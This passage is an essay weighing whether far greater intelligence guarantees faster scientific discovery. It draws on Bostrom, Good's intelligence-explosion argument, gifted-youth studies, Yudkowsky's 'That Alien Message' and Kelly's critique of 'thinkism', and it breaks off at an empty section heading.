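# Does greater intelligence guarantee faster scientific and technological progress?

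## What it means for intelligence to guarantee progress

Forecasts about the far future of technology often assume that a mind much more intelligent than any human would work out new science and build new machines much faster than people do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) wrote in *Superintelligence* that human brain power is arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation, and that a machine far more intelligent than humans could quickly develop medical nanotechnology, molecular manufacturing and self-replicating space probes. Critics, including the physicist David Deutsch, answer that a discovery needs a particular idea, and that no amount of brainpower ensures that anyone will have it.

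Two hypothetical research groups want to know how a certain bacterium survives every known antibiotic. They start on the same day with the same instruments, budget and literature, but one group is far more intelligent. Must that group find the answer first?

Most people would bet on the smarter group, but a good bet is not a guarantee. People who argue about this tend to slide between four claims:

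1. The smarter group usually wins.
2. The smarter group always wins.
3. The smarter group makes the same discoveries as the other group, only sooner.
4. The smarter group makes discoveries that the other group never could.

Strictly, intelligence guarantees faster progress only if the more intelligent group discovers sooner in every case. A group that usually discovers sooner can still be far from meeting that standard. Suppose the decisive idea comes to each of two groups at random, at a steady average rate, and the smarter group's rate is ten times the other's. The smarter group then has a 10/(10 + 1) chance of finding the idea first, or about 91%. If its rate is r times the other's, the probability is r/(r + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Over fifty separate problems, a group with a tenfold advantage has less than a 1% chance of solving all of them first, and a group with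 a hundredfold advantage has about a 61% chance.

Real research is not much like this. Preparation counts, ideas build on one another, and luck matters far less when steady calculation can solve the problem. But the formula does show that if something in the smarter group's way of thinking rules out the right idea, the group's rate is zero, and it loses to any rival whose rate is above zero. The group's framework, meaning the concepts and assumptions that determine which answers a researcher can come up with, might rule the idea out. So might its prior, the weights a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing the evidence.

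### What evidence would bear on each claim

To test whether greater intelligence usually brings faster progress, we would compare many researchers or groups with roughly equal resources, using a measure of ability taken before the results came in. If the abler ones come first more often, the claim holds despite exceptions.

A single clear case in which the less intelligent party made a discovery first, with the same data and tools, would refute the claim that greater intelligence always brings faster progress. Even a thousand cases in which the more intelligent party came first would not prove it, so its defenders need an argument from the nature of search or reasoning as well as a track record. If they answer a counterexample by saying that the loser can't have been the more intelligent party, they make the claim true by definition, and it no longer predicts anything. Bostrom's essay comes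 close to this when it says of superintelligence that, "by definition, it would be much better at inventing than we are". He defines superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain, so the inference is fair if inventing is such a domain. That leaves open whether a machine that outperforms people at everything else would count as superintelligent, and even a much better inventor could sometimes be beaten to an invention.

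"The same discoveries, only sooner" assumes that both groups are heading for the same results. The obvious evidence for this is multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. But *Measure for Measure* points out that researchers who have never met still share background knowledge. Another test is to give a system only what people knew before some past discovery and see whether it reaches the same result.

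The claim that a smarter group would make discoveries its rival never could is the hardest to support, because the rival's failure so far is weak evidence that it can't succeed. With enough paper and patience, a person can carry out every step of any computer program by hand, so if the smarter group is a machine, "never" has to mean not within a lifetime, or not within the lifetime of a civilisation. This claim is also independent of the claim that the smarter group would make the same discoveries sooner. A group might find things its rival never could and still miss half of what the rival finds.

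### Intelligence as search

Intelligence here means the ability to find good solutions to many kinds of problem, by generating candidates and selecting the best of them. A researcher who is superb at selecting can still be stuck if nobody has proposed the right candidate.

The best-known formal definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected more than 70 others along the way, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Intelligence, for Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, the intelligence Υ of an agent π is

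Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of that environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) informally describes the measure as the sum of how well the agent does in every environment, with simpler environments counting for more.

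The result is a weighted sum, which *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) calls expected performance. A more intelligent agent by this definition does better on average, but not necessarily in every environment. Suppose there are two environments, with weights 1/2 and 1/4. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first, simpler one and 0.1 in the second, for a total of 0.475. Agent B scores 0.5 in both, for a total of 0.375. A is more intelligent, but B scores five times higher in the second environment. If the unsolved problem is the second environment, the less intelligent agent should do better.

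Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, which they use for another purpose, also shows that a worse strategy can beat the best one by luck. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to guess one every round. A player who always guesses two will be right in a quarter of the rounds, and the best possible player will be wrong in all of those. Extra intelligence doesn't help, because fair coins have no pattern to learn. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes its guess, and its intelligence starts to help only then.

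Some definitions of intelligence include speed. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky quotes the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who define intelligence as "the power to rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks like an immense search space. Legg and Hutter similarly observe that trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually succeed without much intelligence, and they reserve the term for adapting and learning as quickly as the problem allows. Under definitions like these, it is almost true by definition that more intelligent minds find solutions faster across problems taken together, though whether they do so on any particular problem is still an open question.

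### Three ways to be more intelligent

"Far more intelligent" can also mean quite different things about how the smarter group works. In his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separates three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary written for a reading group on the book, describes them as follows:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
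- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is especially good at tasks that split into parallel parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. It need not be faster at the things they can do, although EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, an entry in the wiki of the effective altruism community's discussion site, requires it to be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

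The summary compares how the forms would perform at finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one person. Nobody knows what it would mean to multiply quality by ten.

Each form suits a different claim about the two groups. Speed best fits "the same discoveries, only sooner", because a sped-up copy of the ordinary group would have the same thoughts in the same order. It would also reach the same dead ends, and escape them only if the original group eventually would. A larger group can make more attempts at once, which helps to the extent that the attempts differ. Quality is the form that could support the claim that the ordinary group "never could" make some discoveries, which is usually argued by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals.

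Bostrom holds that the three forms differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each can do itself, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the other two. This is plausible but slightly circular here, because a fast mind can reach the tasks of a quality superintelligence only by discovering how to build one, and whether fast thinking ensures such a discovery is the question in dispute. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects more broadly that Bostrom's book uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence and spends almost no space defining the term.

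### What counts as faster progress

The speed of progress is how much a field advances in a year, and its direction is which advances the field makes and in what order. Suppose the smarter group tests ten times as many compounds a week as its rival, but all of them come from a chemical family that has no effect on the bacterium. The group is doing more work but getting no closer to an answer, and its extra speed will help only once it has exhausted that family and moved on to others.

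Counting papers or patents hides this problem. A paper is a unit of output, while an advance is a gain in understanding (knowing why the bacterium survives) or in capability (having a drug that kills it), and the two can grow at very different rates. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reports counting the items on four lists of significant advances. By this count, advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of journals rose by about as much, so the number of significant advances would have stayed roughly flat. These figures deserve little weight because the analysis was unpublished and the commenter guessed the growth in scientists from the growth in journals.

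One reply to this claim argues that lists of great advances include only the top layer of knowledge in any period, so their length may stay the same even as many more layers of work accumulate underneath. The same commenter had worked on graphene, the single-atom-thick form of carbon, and says the experiments went from fairly simple to extremely hard within a few years. If this is right, paper counts can overstate the growth of understanding, and lists of breakthroughs can understate it.

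### Contingent, inevitable, path-dependent, unpredictable, indeterminate

People arguing about whether discoveries had to happen use these five words, and often treat several of them as if they meant the same thing. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* quotes political scientist Andreas Schedler, for whom contingency "carries the mark of chance, uncertainty, unpredictability". It is better to distinguish these terms.

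An outcome is contingent if a change in some earlier event or idea would have altered it or made it happen much later. For example, a marble balanced on a ridge can roll into either valley, depending on the slightest push. Ben-Menahem's *Historical contingency* treats contingency as a matter of degree, with an outcome being more contingent the more sensitive it is to its starting conditions.

A discovery is inevitable if nearly every course of history with continued inquiry would have reached it at about the same stage, just as a marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. According to Kinzel's *State of the field*, the philosopher Ian Hacking tests for inevitability in science by asking whether any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would contain or imply the same results. Hacking put himself at 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly inevitabilist) to 5 (strongly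 contingentist).

A process is path-dependent if early steps change which later steps are likely. The first person to cross a snowy field leaves tracks, the next person finds it easier to follow them, and by evening there is a path that nobody planned. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, writes that if science is path-dependent, its content in 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because so many alternative routes had closed in between.

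An outcome is unpredictable if nobody can know it beforehand, even if it is already fixed. Suppose an official draws the winning lottery ticket at noon and announces it at eight. Between the draw and the announcement, the ticket holders cannot know who has won or change the result.

Progress is indeterminate if present conditions and the level of intelligence applied do not fix its course or speed. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, for example, nothing about a radioactive atom today fixes when it will decay. If a team used a Geiger counter's readings to choose which sample to test first, the date of its discovery would be indeterminate on this interpretation, however intelligent its members were.

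These properties can combine in surprising ways. The lottery is unpredictable and settled. The marble on the ridge is contingent, but the push can fully determine its fall. Bouterse makes the same point with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Someone can believe that physical law fixed every event of that day and still sensibly say that the archduke might have survived and the First World War might not have happened, because a world almost indistinguishable from ours could have gone the other way. An inevitable outcome can also involve chance along the way, since histories that split at random may converge again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all" for finite agents such as humans. For example, we can predict when about half of a large sample of radioactive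 atoms will have decayed, but not when a given atom will decay.

The case that matters most for the two groups is an inevitable discovery reached by a contingent route. *Other Histories, Other Sciences* notes that a discovery can consistently be both. If so, the explanation of the bacterium's resistance is bound to emerge eventually, but the date depends on which route a group happens to take, and the less intelligent group may happen to take the shorter one.

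Even a claim that something was bound to happen depends on conditions. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Kinzel presents as a bold inevitabilist, accepted that a collapse in funding could end research in particle physics. Northcott (2026), in *Historical Necessity*, goes further and treats necessity as relative, and as a property of historical explanations rather than of history itself. On that view, "the smarter group was bound to win" is incomplete until someone specifies what could have varied, such as the money, the instruments, or perhaps which of its members happened to have a certain idea.

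## The case that smarter minds discover more, and the evidence from people

Most versions of the argument that smarter minds would discover far more go back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

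Good didn't limit the argument to designing machines. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", because machines would do the inventing from then on. The fuller case combines his reasoning with claims from Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher David Chalmers:

1. Humans outdid the other apes because they think better.
2. Nothing suggests that human brains are near the limit of how well anything can think.
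3. Machines could think faster than humans, run as many copies, and eventually reason better too.
4. So machines would make discoveries much faster than humans do.

The case also assumes that a mind able to make a discovery will make it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, qualifies his premises with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He assumes that otherwise, someone with the capacity and enough motivation to do something will do it in reasonably favourable circumstances. This is true of baking bread, where the baker already knows the steps, but less obviously true of discovery. A mathematician may have every skill a proof requires and still spend forty years without thinking of the trick that makes it work.

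### Humans and other apes

Bostrom attributes human dominance to our brains rather than our muscles or teeth, and points out that every invention and theory came from a human mind. This shows that discovery needs minds, but not that more intelligence would bring more discoveries. Similarly, every posted letter goes through a postbox, but people wouldn't write twice as many letters if there were twice as many postboxes.

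In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues from evolution that improvements in intelligence kept bringing benefits. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of the difference lies in how they work, because natural selection can change the size of an organ fairly quickly. Selection kept producing improvements without foresight, and each one doesn't seem to have taken ten times as long as the last, so researchers who can plan ahead ought to do better. He admits that this is hard to quantify, because the fossil record contains skulls and stone tools but no direct measurements of intelligence.

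The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), that humans got ahead mainly by copying one another, and so built up skills over many generations that no individual could have worked out alone. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post that applies Henrich's argument to AI, gives the example of Arctic explorers who starved because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge of how to build igloos, hunt local animals and make suitable clothing. Another of its examples is the Romans, who were no less intelligent than people today but over generations never invented anything like the Hindu-Arabic numerals that children now learn at school.

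Henrich's account has some merit. Human brains have changed little in 10,000 years, while the rate of discovery has risen enormously, so better brains can't explain the rise. His account also fits an experiment in which the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause and effect, but far better at learning from a demonstration. Toddlers are a poor guide to what adults can do, though, so the result doesn't show that humans and chimpanzees are equally intelligent.

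*Limits to Learning* nevertheless puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none", which is hard to believe. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua spent nine months in much the same culture as the boy but never learned to speak. A change in the brain seems to have been necessary before culture could accumulate. The post includes a version of this idea, describing humans as pre-programmed by evolution to imitate.

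Predictions about machines depend on what kind of change this was. Suppose each generation of a group invents ten new skills and passes on 90% of the skills it already has. The total settles at 100, where the group loses ten skills each generation and gains ten. If the group gets better at copying and passes on 99%, the total settles at 1,000, ten times as many skills, even though the group is no more inventive than before.

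A modest change in cognition could therefore have had an enormous one-time effect. A similar step above the human level might not have the same effect, because a smarter machine and its human rivals would start with the same recorded knowledge. Yudkowsky himself asks how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from smarter individuals, and how much from a one-time gain when humans became able to accumulate knowledge.

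But if humans succeeded by passing on knowledge, as Henrich argues, machines may be better at this than humans are. A human scientist needs more than twenty years to learn what earlier scientists found out, but, as Bostrom notes, a new copy of a machine can start with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated.

### How much room there is above the human level

Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human thinking is close to what physics allows. In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes humans as probably the "stupidest possible biological species" capable of starting a technological civilisation (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). If intelligence rose gradually, the first species to cross the threshold would have been only just above it. Yudkowsky adds that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and that he knows of no reason why building intelligence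 should suddenly become much harder just above the human level.

Bostrom also notes that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, though he suspects that better ways of thinking will matter more than raw speed. Chalmers also separates speed from better thinking, and gives an example of what speed alone might do. Suppose machines design computer chips and need two years of their own working time to double chip speed. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop the process before then, but he thinks machines could still become far faster than humans.

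The claim that minds could be smarter than ours seems the safest of the four in this case. But better thinking doesn't always achieve more. At noughts and crosses, a superintelligence would still only draw with a careful ten-year-old, because the child already plays perfectly. Chess leaves much more room to improve on human play. Research problems probably vary in the same way, and we can't work out from the limits of the human brain which ones greater intelligence would help with.

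### From better to far faster

Even if smarter machines would discover more, they might not discover much more. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that the explosive growth Good and his successors expect would follow.

Bostrom's 2014 book models that growth as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

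Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. Suppose the system does the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. Everything then depends on whether improvements become harder to find:

| Recalcitrance as intelligence doubles | Rate of change | Result |
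| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves | proportional to I² | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before |
| Stays the same | proportional to I | Every doubling takes the same time |
| Doubles | constant | Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before |

An intelligence explosion in the strongest sense requires the case in the first row. Bostrom supports that case with the history of computing. He argues that if computers doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort going into them stayed roughly constant, recalcitrance must have fallen as capacity rose. Thorstad replies that hardware capacity kept doubling about every two years (Moore's law) between 1971 and 2014 only because labour and capital increased hugely, while the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Hardware capacity is also different from intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in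 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad argues more broadly that research is like fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be shortened, speeding up everything else will never make it more than ten times faster. Physical experiments might limit research in the same way.

 

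One of Thorstad's arguments is weaker than it looks, because whether progress appears linear or exponential can depend on the units. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. But Elo is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

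Thorstad argues against sustained, explosive growth. Diminishing returns are a weaker objection to the claim that the smarter of two groups will be ahead, because discoveries get harder for both. Suppose the first discovery takes one unit of effort, the second two, the third three and so on, and that the smarter group does ten times as much effective work a year. At any given date it will have made only about 3.2 times as many discoveries as the other group. If each discovery instead takes twice as much effort as the one before, the smarter group will only ever be three or four discoveries ahead. Yudkowsky describes a similar possibility as an "intelligence fizzle", in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

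The lead doesn't shrink, though, when measured in time. In both examples, a discovery that takes the smarter group five years takes its rival fifty. People who disagree about whether intelligence brings "far faster" progress may partly be disagreeing about whether to count discoveries or years.

Chalmers supports his case for rapid growth by comparing people. Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important, so a fairly small difference in ability seems to produce a large difference in results. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. In his view, plenty of people in Turing's day surpassed him in intelligence but were far worse at designing computers. If so, even among people, the more intelligent person is not always the better inventor, and a single case is not enough to establish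 how often this happens.

### What mathematically gifted children went on to do

The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) describe it as a planned 50-year study of more than 6,000 people in five cohorts. Most entered through talent searches in seventh or eighth grade, after scoring in the top few per cent on ordinary school tests. They then took college entrance exams such as the SAT, meant for students several years older. Very able children tend to bunch at the top of ordinary tests, but their SAT scores spread out about as widely as those of high school seniors. This let the researchers compare the later achievements of the very able and the extremely able.

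Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, followed 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years. They grouped participants by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate), then compared those in each group by their scores on the maths SAT, taken by age 13. Within each group, people with higher early scores were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. Extra years at university therefore don't fully explain why the higher scorers did better. The comparison may understate the effect of ability, because someone who earned a doctorate despite a lower score probably had other strengths, such as persistence.

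RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a page from an IQ-testing site, cites a 2009 review by David Lubinski, one of the study's directors, for the size of the effect. It compares the top and bottom quarters of the top 1% and gives figures of 3.01 for patents and 3.56 for doctorates. The page describes the top quarter as "3.01 times more likely" to obtain patents, but 3.01 is an odds ratio. About 13% of the top quarter and 5% of the bottom quarter held patents, so the top quarter was about 2.75 times as likely to hold one.

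These are large differences for a group in which everyone is exceptional. If you pick one person at random from each quarter, about 83% of the time neither will have a patent. When exactly one does, it will be the person from the top quarter about three times out of four. This is good evidence that the abler person usually, but not always, does better.

Medical Xpress (2016) reports on an even more selective group, 259 adolescents from a separate Duke University programme who scored in the top 0.01%. By age 40, 37% had earned doctorates and 9% held a patent. The patent figure is lower than the 13% for SMPY's top quarter, but the samples aren't directly comparable because the Duke students could qualify on verbal ability alone. That difference may matter quite a lot. *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences* (Park, 2007) followed 2,409 SMPY participants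 and examined their "tilt", or maths score minus verbal score. Overall ability contributed to creative achievement, and the pattern of ability was associated with the kind of creative work people did. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* similarly concludes that the level of ability predicts how much people achieve and the pattern predicts the field they achieve it in.

This evidence is all observational. According to Nature (2016), Stanley wanted to nurture his participants' talents as well as study them, so some of their later success may reflect the help they received. Differences in people's interests and willingness to work may also have played a part. A patent is also a modest achievement, since it may protect only a minor change to a bottle cap.

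### Missed laureates and lost inventors

Critics of intelligence testing often cite an older study, which the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began in 1921. He followed about 1,500 Californian children, most of them with IQs above 135. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys whom his team tested and turned away later did. William Shockley shared the 1956 physics prize for work on the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won the physics prize in 1968.

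The story shows that a childhood test with a high cut-off can miss great scientists. It shows much less about whether intelligence matters, because Nobel Prizes are so rare. Suppose one person in 100,000 wins one, and children with very high scores are fifty times as likely to win as anyone else. Among 1,500 such children, the expected number of laureates is 0.75, and the chance of having none is 47%. The psychologists Russell Warne, Ross Larsen and Jonathan Clark used simulations to make a similar argument in 2020. Shockley and Alvarez also aren't clear counterexamples to the claim that greater intelligence always leads to more discovery, because they weren't working on the same problems with the same tools as Terman's children, and one childhood test is a rough measure of adult ability.

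A much larger study shows how much opportunity affects whether able people become inventors. The economists Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Among children with maths scores from New York City schools, high scorers in third grade were more likely to become inventors, but early scores explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor.

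Bell and colleagues think much of the rest comes from exposure to inventors during childhood. Children who grew up around inventors in a particular technology were more likely to patent in it themselves. Among adults living in Boston, for example, those who had grown up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, a centre for medical devices, were especially likely to patent in that field. Girls were more likely to take up a technology if the inventors around them were women. Better schools or higher general ability don't easily explain such specific patterns, though they might explain why some places produce more inventors.

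### Talent and luck over a career

The studies so far measured whether someone ever patents or publishes. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), the network scientist Roberta Sinatra and colleagues asked how much a scientist's results vary from one paper to the next. They studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least twenty years, and then scientists in other fields. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their publications.

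Their model explains a paper's impact, measured by citations in its first ten years, as the product of two factors:

impact = Q × p

Q is specific to each scientist and stays roughly constant throughout a career. The other factor, p, is luck, which varies from paper to paper but follows the same distribution for every scientist. Luck averages out over many papers, so the researchers could estimate Q from the average logarithm of a scientist's citation counts.

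Suppose Ana has twice Ben's Q, and the natural logarithm of the luck factor p follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of papers have luck factors between 0.37 and 2.7. If each publishes one paper, Ben's will have more impact than Ana's about 31% of the time. If each publishes fifty, Ben's total impact will exceed Ana's less than 1% of the time, but his best paper will still have more impact than her best about 14% of the time.

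Ana is almost certain to contribute more if progress is the sum of many contributions, but if it depends on a single breakthrough, Ben has about a one in seven chance of making the bigger one. A larger advantage for Ana would lower Ben's chances, but even with ten times his Q, she would lose about 5% of the single-paper contests.

Q is not a measure of intelligence, though. Sinatra and colleagues infer it from citations, so it may also include a scientist's reputation, collaborators, equipment and choice of field. The SMPY studies are better evidence that ability matters, because they measured it decades before the outcomes. The Q model is more useful for showing how someone with a real and lasting advantage can still lose often.

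### From gifted people to smarter machines

All these studies compare people with other people, and SMPY compares people within the top 1%. Using them to predict how a superintelligence would perform means extrapolating far beyond the range of ability they measured.

The human figures, such as twice the Q or three times the odds of a patent, could understate what a smarter machine would achieve. Human brains all have similar neurons and designs, and even the most brilliant scientist has only one working life and can't make copies of herself. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than its rivals would have an advantage with no human equivalent.

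They could also be too high. Among people, different mental abilities tend to go together, so a high maths score at age 13 is a sign of strengths that the test never measured. A machine may do brilliantly on every test we give it and still lack something we take for granted in a gifted teenager. The program AlphaGo Zero, for example, surpassed centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days. *Limits to Learning* attributes this to the nature of the game, which let the program generate practically unlimited data by playing against itself. Most of science doesn't offer such a supply of data. The post asks whether a reader would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper from the next fifty years. Anyone who would choose the papers seems to think that researchers lack information more than intelligence.

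## Whether thinking can replace experiments

Anyone who would choose fifty years of future papers over an IQ of 200 probably doubts that a brilliant mind could work out what those papers will report. Yudkowsky thinks it could work out far more than people expect. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night the stars begin to flicker in code. The signal stops after seven weeks and about 4.2 million bits, and scientists have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. Many come to think the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. After a few more pictures, they have worked out much of another universe's physics, though the aliens who sent the message are still trying to teach them the word "rock" thousands of years later.

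The aliens stand for us and the humans for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps as less likely than Newton's theory. It might guess general relativity from a single frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

### What a falling apple can reveal

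On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the probability a reasoner has spread over the remaining possibilities, so twenty bits can pick out one possibility from about a million, as in a game of twenty questions. A small colour webcam frame contains about 7.4 million bits (640 × 480 pixels at 24 bits each), far more than it would take to write down the basic laws of physics.

Yudkowsky's standard for making full use of data is Solomonoff induction. This is a mathematical ideal in which a reasoner with unlimited computing power considers every hypothesis a computer program can express, gives more weight to shorter programs, and updates those weights using everything it sees. Human scientists fall far short of this, and he is probably right that a better reasoner could learn much more from the same data.

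But most of the bits in a picture of an apple have nothing to do with gravity. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who replied to the story in 2023, points out that a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is no more useful than one from a Game Boy camera. The first few frames could reveal that the apple is solid and accelerating, but later frames would mostly repeat the same information, and the 2,001st would add almost nothing.

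Many different laws also fit the same frames. The apple might fall because masses attract each other, because the ground pulls on everything, or because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. (Einstein himself started from the likeness between gravity and acceleration, but he had centuries of astronomy to test his ideas against.) Data can change the odds between two theories only if the theories give the data different probabilities:

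odds after = odds before × (probability of the data under theory A / probability of the data under theory B)

If the shortest program for Einstein's theory is 500 bits longer than the shortest one for Newton's, Solomonoff's reasoner will start with odds of 2^500 (a 151-digit number) to 1 in favour of Newton. If both theories predict the same three frames of the apple, pixel for pixel, they give the frames the same probability, so seeing them doesn't change the odds.

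Yudkowsky did allow that Newton's theory could be ahead of general relativity after three frames. titotal criticises a stronger claim than the story makes, which is that a superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability by then. But the story's weaker claim, that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, means very little at these odds. Solomonoff's reasoner has general relativity on its list before it sees any data, because the list includes every theory that a program can express.

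This evidence seems to count even against Newton's theory, in which all masses attract each other, because two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. The pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds it would move each apple just over a nanometre, and a gentle breeze would push on them billions of times harder. (titotal's figure for the distance is about ten times too small, but no webcam could detect either distance.) Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed heavy lead balls, a sensitive balance and protection from draughts.

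titotal illustrates the argument with one picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity. A reasoner that deduced general relativity from them would have got the physics of that world wrong.

More thinking doesn't settle everything in Yudkowsky's story either. After working on the first picture for ten years, a planet full of Einsteins still has two rival theories. The second picture rules out one of them, and the third forces a major revision of the other.

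*Think Twice* (2013), an essay defending the power of intelligence, gives an example of how much people can infer from very little data. Half the participants in one study recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 × 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. They already knew what Napoleon looked like, so the experiment shows that a few bits can be enough to choose between familiar candidates, which is much easier than discovering an unfamiliar one.

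A real AI would have the advantage of starting with everything humans have written down. titotal accepts that an AI with the same observations could deduce the laws of physics much faster than people did, but the AI would still need those observations.

### Kelly and "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" on his blog The Technium in 2008 for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He calls this belief "a confusion between intelligence and work". In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. Someone has to do experiments on living cells, and these take days, months or years because researchers have to wait for the cells' metabolism. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new"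 without a particle collider.

Some kinds of knowledge require experiments. In 1964 Peter Higgs and other physicists predicted a new particle, and in 2012 researchers at CERN's Large Hadron Collider found it. The 1964 theory was new and turned out to be right, but even if the physicists had been a thousand times smarter, they couldn't have known it was right until someone built a collider and tested it.

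Kelly also doubts that simulations can get round the problem, because a simulation runs faster than reality only by leaving something out. Astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead in seconds, using models that leave out almost everything about the Moon except its position and motion. They know these omissions are harmless because they have checked their predictions against real eclipses. Nobody has checked a simulated human body this way, so even a drug that worked perfectly in one would need testing on people.

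Drawing on Deutsch, the psychologist Steven Pinker writes in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that knowledge comes from forming explanations and testing them against reality, rather than from running an algorithm faster. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, compares discovery to a chain with weak links. An AI could design a brilliant drug, but the drug would still have to get through clinical trials, regulatory approval and large-scale manufacturing. Some of the necessary knowledge might also be unwritten. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited Henry Ford's factories because they couldn't learn his methods from blueprints.

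Frey's argument is mostly about putting discoveries to use. A drug that regulators never approve may still be a scientific advance, so his weak links limit technology more than they limit understanding.

Neither Frey nor Kelly thinks that AI will make no difference. Kelly expects it to speed up discovery significantly, but argues against the idea of instant progress. *Think Twice* also offers evidence that a lack of thinking sometimes holds up progress. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but the first one on record to carry people flew in 1783. Slow experiments, such as those that have to wait for cells to divide, didn't cause the delay. This doesn't show that greater intelligence would have produced the idea, though, since plenty of intelligent people lived in those centuries without having it.

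### Benthall's limits on a self-improving reasoner

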